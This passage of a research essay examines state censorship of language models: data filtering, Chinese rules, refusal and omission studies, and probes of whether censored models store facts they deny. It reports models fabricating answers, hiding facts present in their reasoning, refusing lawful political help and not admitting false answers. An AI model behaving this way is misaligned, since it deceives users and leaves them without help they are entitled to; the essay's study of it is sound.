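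Uneven access should produce scattered errors, whereas separate national accounts should produce answers that favour the country whose language the user speaks. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the second pattern when it tested eleven models in twelve languages on 21 inventions that more than one nation claims. The models named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov as a claimant to the radio in 85 per cent of answers in Russian but in only about half of those in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. They named Alexander Graham Bell almost every time in every language.

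Yet only 4.6 per cent of the answers gave one inventor as settled fact without mentioning a rival. The models could describe the dispute in every language, and the language mainly affected which inventor they emphasized. This is good evidence that language changes emphasis, but weak evidence that a model holds different beliefs in Russian and Italian. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may only reflect names occurring together more often in some languages' texts.

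A better test would look at disputed facts and at more than the answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model which gets everything right is automatically consistent, so researchers need to separate consistency from accuracy. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does this by taking the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measuring what share it still judges correctly in another language:

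consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

This avoids rewarding a model that is wrong in both languages. The method also trains a probe in each language to check whether the correct judgement is present before the model answers.

Researchers could apply the same method to the killings in Beijing in June 1989. Suppose a model answers that they happened when prompted in English, but that they didn't when prompted in Chinese. If the probe scores the killings as true in both languages, only the output differs. If the probe's score reverses in Chinese, the model may have a separate account of the events for that language, or it may only be representing what a mainland speaker would say. Chinese prompts in the style of a newspaper from Taipei, where the press is free to report the killings, would help distinguish these explanations, because they change the likely speaker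 but not the language.

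## Can a state keep a fact out of a model by removing it from the training data?

The scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment made a model's answers more favourable, but it didn't remove anything the model had already been trained on. A state that controls a developer can also delete reports of an unwelcome fact before training begins. In the earlier PMI example, deletion broke the association between a square and a massacre, at least for an idealised learner. With a real model, deletion works only if a filter finds the right passages among hundreds of millions of documents and the model doesn't infer the missing fact from what remains.

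The best evidence comes from safety research. Some developers want to keep models from learning the science behind certain weapons, and a censor could use the same methods to keep them from learning historical facts.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents to remove biology that people could misuse. They began with a keyword search, which takes little computation. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on the unwanted subject, and the filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then estimate how likely each flagged document was to concern the subject. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to train the model.

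On a mixed test set, the keyword search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably lower in the real collection, where relevant documents are rarer. Keywords alone removed 8.42 per cent of the collection, or about 35 million documents. The filter removed only 0.94 per cent when the classifier also had to rate a document as more likely relevant than not. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents that keywords alone removed were irrelevant.

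Political events are likely to be harder to filter than virology, because words like "tank" and "square" appear in writing on many subjects, while the technical terms of virology rarely appear outside it. Some writers also evade censors on purpose, as Chinese internet users have done by calling 4 June "May 35th", which a list of obvious keywords would miss. Even a filter that catches 98 per cent of 100,000 documents about an event lets 2,000 through.

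Deleting whole documents is also crude, since a long history of Beijing may mention the crackdown in a single sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens to try to keep medicine out of small models while leaving the rest of biology in. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French sentence in them.

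The filter has to cover post-training as well. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that must know nothing after a given date, expresses the condition as follows for a piece of text r:

t(r) = max{t_pre(r), t_post(r)}

Each t is 1 if the text appears in that stage's data and 0 if it doesn't, so one appearance at either stage makes the total 1. A developer who carefully filtered the pretraining text could still reintroduce the fact by training the assistant on answers from an unfiltered foreign model.

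### What does a filtered model lose?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, then gave them two tests on the removed subject. The first test gave the model a question and four possible answers to choose from. The second gave it only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. They dropped 405 questions from the first test because three other models could answer them from the answer options alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

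| Training data | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Filtered by keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Filtered by keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests. But the training data still included general biology, and a model trained on general biology can rule out some wrong answers without any training on the removed subject.

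Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth. Filtering depends on accurate labels, and it became much less effective when they added even slightly more errors to the classifier's output. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more harmless text and weakens the model generally.

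It is also harder to restore a fact to a model that never learned it than to one trained to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a topic. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge. They also resisted about 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject itself. Instructing a model to ignore information it has learned is weaker still. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a review of the use of language models in economic forecasting, cites a finding that a 52 per cent gap remains between models given this instruction and models that truly lack the information.

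This durability probably wouldn't extend to a single historical fact. The removed biology was a large body of specialised knowledge that a model needs a great deal of text to learn. "The army shot civilians in Beijing in June 1989" is one sentence, and anyone who can retrain the model could presumably teach it that fact with a small set of articles.

Attitudes are harder to filter out than facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. If they are right, a censor could remove reports of a massacre but would struggle to remove a model's habit of criticising governments.

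### Can a model work out what is missing?

Deleting every statement of a fact from the training data still leaves indirect evidence of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such evidence. In one experiment, they labelled Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of its distance and direction from other cities. No statement named Paris, and all the other cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it.

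No single distance identifies City 50337 as Paris, but several together do. If the city is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle that passes near both Paris and Bamako in Mali. The distance from Tokyo rules out Bamako, because Tokyo is about 9,700 kilometres from Paris and 13,700 from Bamako. The circles around Sydney and Tokyo can still cross at two points, and the distance from a third city will usually show which is correct.

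After training, the researchers asked the model which city City 50337 was, what country it was in, and what people commonly ate there. Across the five disguised cities, the model answered correctly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. It seems to have made the connection during training, because GPT-3.5 without that training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts.

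Later tests also found that models can make such inferences, but not reliably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced certain examples in its training data. It did this for only some of the chatbots' behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models that learned to always choose the riskier option could sometimes report that they were risky, even though the training examples showed only the choices.

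A censored event would be a harder case than City 50337. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, while a model trained on censored text has no account of the massacre to connect anything to. GPT-3.5 also had about 5,000 hints per city, all in much the same form and nearly all accurate to within some added noise. The label showed which hints belonged together, whereas a curfew notice and an obituary share no label. The label may not be essential, since models also beat the baseline on a task that gave the hidden information no name. But none of these experiments removed a real historical event from the text and left its consequences in.

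The period models described earlier cannot fill this gap, and neither can the models described in *Wieszcz-XIX*, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. A date cutoff removes both the event and its consequences from the training data, leaving only what led up to it. A proper test would remove reports of one event, keep later text about its effects, and compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered data.

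It is uncertain how scale affects filtering. Filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but larger models were also better at combining hints. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Their largest model was far smaller than any leading model of 2026.

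### A shooting and a famine

The more other facts an unwelcome fact affects, the more a censor has to remove to hide it. A remark that one official made to another in private may survive in only one memoir. If the censor deletes the memoir and everything that quotes it, a model cannot infer the words from the remaining data.

A famine is very different. Population figures obey a simple identity:

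deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births + net migration

Suppose a province had 20.0 million people at the start of a three-year period and 19.2 million at the end, with 1.2 million births and no net migration. A censor has deleted the death figures and every mention of famine. The remaining figures still imply 2.0 million deaths. At an ordinary death rate of 1 per cent a year, there would have been about 0.6 million, so there were roughly 1.4 million excess deaths.

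The censor could delete the other columns for those years, but famines also reduce births, so fewer children start school seven years later, there are fewer recruits and brides after twenty years, and fewer people retire after sixty. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and its effects would appear in many such series. Hiding it by omission would mean removing most of the country's demographic record for two generations, which would make the model useless to planners and economists. Otherwise, the censor would have to rewrite the figures to keep them consistent with one another, which requires falsifying documents as well as removing them.

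The shootings of June 1989 lie between these cases. A city of ten million people with a death rate of six per thousand has 60,000 deaths a year. A thousand more would raise the total by less than 2 per cent, which could easily be ordinary variation. The political traces are much clearer, since the Party dismissed its general secretary and Western governments imposed arms embargoes. A capable model could infer from these that something serious happened that June, but it would have much less evidence of how many people died, or on which streets. A state might therefore withhold the details of the killing more easily than the existence of a crisis.

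Even if the traces are enough for a model to infer the removed fact, they may not settle the point the state disputes. The population figures show that people died, but not whether bad weather or government policy was to blame. To work that out, a model would need harvest reports, grain quotas and weather records, and a censor could concentrate on removing those.

A model may also fail to use a fact that it could derive. Treutlein and colleagues tested immediate answers. A newer model that reasons at length before answering might calculate the excess deaths correctly when asked about the population figures, but still write an essay about those years without mentioning hunger.

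### What happens when the model can look things up?

Filtering affects what a model has stored, but many models now also search the web or read documents that users supply. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the removed subject and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. Although the filtered models had lost the facts, they did well because they could still read about them.

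A state that relies on omission must therefore control the model's sources too. This is easiest at home, where it can restrict the search engine and already blocks foreign websites. It is nearly impossible for a model that people can download and run abroad with any search tool they like. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a fact gains little from asking a model to do it. But a model can also bring up a fact its user never thought to look for, for example when it summarises a long report.

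The developer can also use post-training to make the model refuse. Circuit breaking made it harder for O'Brien and colleagues' models to use a supplied passage, although no defence they tested held up against further training combined with a supplied passage. A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline medical questions, and the model trained without medical tokens learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, without refusing many other questions. They suspect that it had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It was much worse at distinguishing one medical specialty from another, so a state might find it easy to block everything about June 1989 but hard to allow some approved parts of the subject.

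Officials may need facts that the public version lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another method that confines the unwanted knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in the private one.

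### Why ignorance is not belief

Removing all text about an event from the training data doesn't teach a model the official version. As in the PMI example, the state would have to add text to do that.

The state also can't rely on such a model to give no answer where it lacks the facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, calls a second world war unlikely. Nobody trained Talkie to deny the war, but its answer is a reasonable guess from the text it was trained on.

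Some tests of belief would not distinguish an ignorant model from one that sincerely held the official version. Both would give a low estimate of gunshot admissions to Beijing's hospitals that week, the ignorant model because such injuries are normally rare there. Showing both models the hospital records would be a better test. The ignorant model might simply accept the numbers, because it has no conflicting account. A model that held the official version would have to explain them away, perhaps by calling the records forgeries or by attributing the wounds to armed rioters.

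## What do governments require of models, and what do the models then say?

A developer who filters a subject out of a model's training data can't be sure what the model will say about it, and Chinese law holds the developer responsible for the answer. China's rules therefore cover outputs as well as data. They include more detail on what a model must avoid than on what it must affirm.

### The legal requirements

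The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, in a translation from the law firm Sidley (2023), requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values". The twelve official values include prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism, but none is a claim about what happened in 1989. The rest of the clause prohibits services from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the nation's image or undermining national unity and social stability.

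Providers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. The Measures exempt organisations that do not offer their models to the public in China.

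Technical standards turn these duties into tests. An earlier document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes how providers should assess the training text, the model and its safety measures. The contents list in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes one bank of questions for testing generated content and another for testing refusals. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the trade website Tech Jack Solutions, it is recommended, not mandatory. It calls for at least 2,000 test questions, a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a 5 per cent threshold for contaminated training data.

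That threshold alone would not keep an unwelcome fact out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology that made up less than 1 per cent of their documents, yet the model trained on the unfiltered documents had learned a good deal of it. In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET also finds it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

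American measures have a narrower reach so far. A July 2025 order on ideological neutrality applies to models that the federal government buys, so it does not directly bind companies that don't want federal contracts. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) considers the FTC's premise speculative. Still, officials who can decide what counts as a distortion have some influence over how models answer.

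| Rule | What it asks for | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 4 | Core socialist values, no subversive content | Both |
| China, Article 7 | Lawful training data | Data |
| China, Article 17 | Assessment and filing before release | Both |
| China, 2025 standard | Data threshold, keywords, test questions | Both |
| US order of 2025 | Neutral models for federal use | Outputs |
| FTC proposal of 2026 | No hidden ideological distortion of facts | Outputs |

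Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the technical requirements apply Article 4 to the content of training text, so the article governs data as well as outputs. A companion standard on training data, whose draft CSET translated, lists violations of the core socialist values first among its risks.

In practice, Chinese regulators seem to judge a model mainly by its answers. Pan and Xu quote a finding by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that the regulator's audits focused on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had improved their systems for blocking sensitive content. A company can pass such a test with a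 filter that intercepts the question before it reaches the model.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, normally in 100 separate conversations with each model. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

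When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals, the Chinese models generally gave shorter answers.

Neither censored training text nor weaker technology is a sufficient explanation for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If decades of censorship had left too little Chinese text about these subjects, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology doesn't explain why the gap between the two groups shrank on 30 less sensitive questions.

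ChatGLM was the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the 2023 Measures, and it also refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish causation. They could only observe existing models, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain why it refused less.

Pan and Xu limited the less sensitive questions to subjects that people in China can look up on Baidu, and excluded dissidents and acts of repression. The state has a public position on many of the remaining subjects, such as the top leaders, and a model can repeat it. The Chinese models refused more often on the full set of questions, which includes subjects that the state prefers nobody to discuss.

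### Omission and fabrication

A model can also conform by answering inaccurately instead of refusing. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. BaiChuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM, but both gave completely inaccurate answers about 8 per cent of the time.

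Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccuracy. In refutation, the model disputes the question. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship omitted the system that blocks foreign websites and said that the government manages the internet according to law. In fabrication, the model makes something up, as when one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

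The first two answers are at least close to official doctrine, but the third is not. China convicted Liu of inciting subversion, and no official account describes him as a Japanese scientist. The model may have guessed because it had learned little about him, which Pan and Xu acknowledge can happen. A censor might still be satisfied, since the user does not find out who Liu was. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a different version of DeepSeek apologised and declined to answer when asked about him.

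Omission is harder to measure than refusal because researchers must decide what a complete answer would include. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80 per cent of the models had included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but its answers often contained omissions by this measure.

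But this is weak evidence of deliberate censorship. On crimes, the models reached the 80 per cent level for only 9 of 57 people born in China. Most of the models were Western, so the standard of completeness was largely Western too. Wenxiaoyan also generally gave shorter answers, which leave more out on any subject.

### What do the models avoid?

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers a refusal, using 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. On each of 18 topics, the user wanted either to express an opinion or to organise other people, and either supported or opposed the government. Each request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed.

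Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 per cent of requests in English about China. They refused 24.0 per cent of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with petitions in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

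The purpose of the request also mattered. The table gives the percentage of requests that the Chinese models refused, averaged over all three settings.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 23.6 | 41.7 |
| Organises other people | 53.7 | 65.7 |

The refusal rate rose by about 27 percentage points when a request involved organising people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media had a similar priority, leaving up much harsh criticism but removing posts that could help people act together.

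The averages also set limits on how often the models refused to help someone support the Chinese government. Each of the four kinds of request made up a quarter of those about China, so their refusal rates must add up to 4 × 86.1 = 344.4. Even if the models refused all requests of the other three kinds, the rate for opinions in support of the government would be at least

344.4 − 300 = 44.4 per cent

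The refusal rate can be at most 3 × 23.6 = 70.8 per cent, which would mean that the models refused none of these requests in the other two settings. So they refused between 44 and 71 per cent of requests for help expressing support for the Chinese government. By the same reasoning, they refused at least 44 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government.

A model trained only for consistent doctrine should readily help with such requests. But a cautious company has reasons to refuse them, since any rally can get out of control and a clumsy tribute can embarrass the person it praises. Pan and Xu describe an extreme case of such caution, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

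The models can apparently distinguish critical opinions from attempts to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that always complied correctly classified 95.2 per cent of the critical opinions as not mobilising anyone. Yet in the main experiment, the four Chinese models refused about 42 per cent of the requests involving critical opinions.

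Liu and colleagues counted requests blocked by a provider's content filter as refusals, so some of the refusals may not have come from the models. In Chinese, the models refused outright less often but deflected more, avoiding direct help in 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore make them look more helpful than they were. The effect of organising people was about the same in both languages, but the effect of a Chinese setting was much smaller in Chinese. The Chinese-language results are preliminary.

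A developer's nationality predicts refusals less reliably than the setting of the request does. On a separate set of harmful requests, Chinese models refused more often than American ones, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. However, each group had only four models, and about a quarter of the possible ways of assigning nationalities to the eight models would have produced a difference at least as large. American models also refused 22.9 per cent of the requests for help with political activity in China, and none of those about a foreign democracy.

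### Russian and American models

The Russian models that Noels and colleagues tested, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about people born in Russia most often, and both refused a very high share of questions in Russian. They often gave the same refusal to different questions, which suggests a separate filter with a prepared reply. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters, refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries most often. Companies may therefore be most cautious about the politics of their main markets, whether or not there is a state doctrine to protect.

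In August 2026, Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that American models avoid criticising some foreign leaders. These reports drew mainly on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. It sent all its requests in English from Australia, asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places.

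The models refused 34 per cent of these requests about places that punish criticism of the authorities, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent of those about places that do not, such as Britain and Chile. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none of the five against Xi Jinping.

These refusals did not reflect a favourable view of the governments concerned. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi. But whenever it answered whether a user should support a government or leader in one of the restrictive places, it said no, nearly always citing human rights. The models were less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest in those places, but they often cited the legal and physical risks to protesters.

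The results for Taiwan are also evidence against the idea that the models had absorbed Beijing's doctrine. Taiwan protects political speech, but the models' refusal rate for it was the fifth highest of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. Beijing denounces Lai as a separatist, so a model that followed its doctrine would be unlikely to refuse these requests.

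The Board could not determine why the models behaved as they did. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, later suggested two reasons to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Do amerických AI modelů proniká čínská cenzura*. The behavior may be a safety measure to protect users in countries where criticizing a leader can mean prison, or the companies may have paid too little attention to inconsistent answers. State-controlled media in the training data could also contribute, but the Board's test cannot separate that influence from the companies' own choices.

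### From refusing to reciting

Refusal may be becoming less important in Chinese models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to recent models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. They did not always endorse those positions, though. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it said yes and described the violations as extensively documented.

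This seems to conflict with the high refusal rates that Liu and colleagues found, since both studies tested Qwen3.8 Max. Liu and colleagues' average refusal rate for requests about China is high enough that each of their four models must have refused at least 44 per cent of them. The most likely explanation is that the studies asked for different things. Ozerov mostly asked questions, which a model can answer with an official statement, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity, which a company can regard as more dangerous than answering questions.

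Endorsing an official position is closer to doctrine than refusing to answer, but it may still be only output conformity. Ozerov told several models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Chinese models also usually became less favourable to China, and refused less often, when Ozerov ran them inside coding-agent software. A regulator who tests a model only as a chatbot in China could therefore misjudge how consistently it follows the official line.

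## Do censored models internally represent the facts they deny?

If a model's answers about China change with the company it is supposedly working for, it has probably learned more than the official version, but its ordinary answers don't show how much more. To find out, researchers have compared a censored model's answers with the reasoning it writes beforehand, trained censored models to be honest about unrelated subjects, and searched their internal vectors for political features. The results are good evidence that several Chinese models store facts that they usually deny or leave out. It is harder to determine whether the models treat those facts as true.

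### What DeepSeek writes before it answers

Some models write out their reasoning before answering. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had access to it and left it out. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such omissions in DeepSeek-R1, which shows both its reasoning and its answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles suppressed by Chinese censors, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

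On 12 topics the model returned nothing or an error message. For the rest, the researchers counted how many words from the topic's name appeared in each text:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

The score was 0 for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 per cent), meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer never did. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and with none of the 20 comparison topics. With so few comparison topics, though, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that none scored 0 even if their underlying rate were also 11.1 per cent. The better evidence is that relevance scores overall were significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

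A more serious problem is that the words came from the question. A model that reasons about a question usually starts by restating it, so a score of 0 shows that the answer changed the subject, not that it concealed a fact contained in the reasoning. A model that had learned nothing about a protest could score 0 by restating the question and then talking about something else. An answer that named the protest and then denied it took place could score 100.

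Qiu and colleagues also compared the content of R1's answers with that of answers based on its reasoning. They gave the reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have reached. R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency", "objective" and "data". On general topics, they contained more words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. But V3 received the reasoning as bare text and may sometimes have reviewed it instead of answering the original question. This would explain why "review", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the missing words.

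The method may not work at all on the historical topics, which are the most relevant to doctrine. About a quarter of the 19 historical topics triggered some form of censorship, yet V3's answers stayed close to R1's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1 may have gone off topic during its reasoning. If so, the written reasoning reveals no more than the answer does.

### What honesty training brings out

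Casademunt and colleagues checked for specific facts. An AI model wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Great Leap Forward, Tibet and Liu Xiaobo. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for testing. Each of the more than 1,500 reference facts appeared in at least three of the 20 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave to the same question, and a Google model checked each fact.

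The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with Chinese politics. In some examples an assistant deceived a user and then admitted it, and in others it answered honestly although its instructions encouraged it to deceive. Each model answered every test question ten times before this training and ten times after. For each set of ten answers, the table gives the percentage of reference facts that the answers stated more often than they contradicted, contradicted more often than they stated, or left out.

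| | Stated | Contradicted | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 26 | 44 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 73 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, after | 77 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 1 | 1 |

The smaller model's answers contained nearly three times as many facts after training that had taught it none of them, so it must have stored them already. The method generally worked better when the censored models had generated the training examples themselves, so the facts did not come from a Western model through those examples.

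It is less clear that the models became more honest in general. Training on a standard set of ordinary chat examples also made their answers more truthful, so almost any further training may remove some of the censorship. That would fit Ball and Hackemann's view that post-training has a shallow effect that more training can undo. Some other methods changed only the text the model received, and these also worked on three much larger Chinese models. With the best of them, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 stated 92 per cent of the facts, up from 26 per cent. No method eliminated all false answers.

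These figures can't show how often censored models hide facts in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely. Their selection also favoured false answers over refusals. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored close to 0, so a question the model always refused was less likely to be among the lowest scores.

### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

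Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of their own answers were false. In one version they showed a model its answer as if another model had written it, and in another they asked the model, right after it answered, whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers it caught and the share of true answers it accepted. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

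| Method | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 92 | 96 |
| Same model, answer shown as another's | 86 | 83 |
| Same model, asked about its last answer | 75 | 34 |
| Probe | 71 | 83 |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers almost as well as the uncensored model did, but the gap was wider for the smaller model. Some of the difference may be due to ability rather than censorship. The test was also easier because the researchers left out answers that were partly right or for which their measures gave conflicting results.

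The smaller model did worse than guessing when asked about its last answer. It admitted to inaccuracy after about 52 per cent of its truthful answers (with a margin of error of about nine percentage points) and only 21 per cent of its untruthful ones. It scored 83 per cent on the other version, where the same answers were attributed to a different author. The model's ability to recognise a false answer apparently has little influence on whether it admits to giving one.

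Asking a model to judge someone else's text can be enough to trigger censorship. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese model Doubao only to classify political requests, it refused 62 times out of 432, and every refusal concerned organising people in China. When a censored model is used as a judge, its answers may therefore not reflect everything it can recognise.

Probes avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the model says, but it is uncertain what this one measured. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the model gave the same true statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They take its success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. But since the statement was the same in both cases, the probe had to learn from the difference in instructions.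 It may detect something closer to whether the situation calls for saying false things. Its success would still show that the model's internal state when it gives a censored answer resembles its state when it is told to be inaccurate.

### A dictionary for two models

The experiments so far begin with facts or questions the researchers chose. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead searched for differences between two models without specifying in advance which ones to look for. Their tool builds on the sparse autoencoders used by Bangachev and colleagues, which each have a dictionary of features for a single model.

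A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text, which gives a vector xᴬ from model A and a vector xᴮ from model B. The crosscoder calculates how strongly each feature i is present in the text, a number fᵢ that is 0 for nearly all features. Each feature has one direction in model A, dᵢᴬ, and another in model B, dᵢᴮ. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder rebuilds both vectors from the same list of strengths:

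xᴬ ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

xᴮ ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

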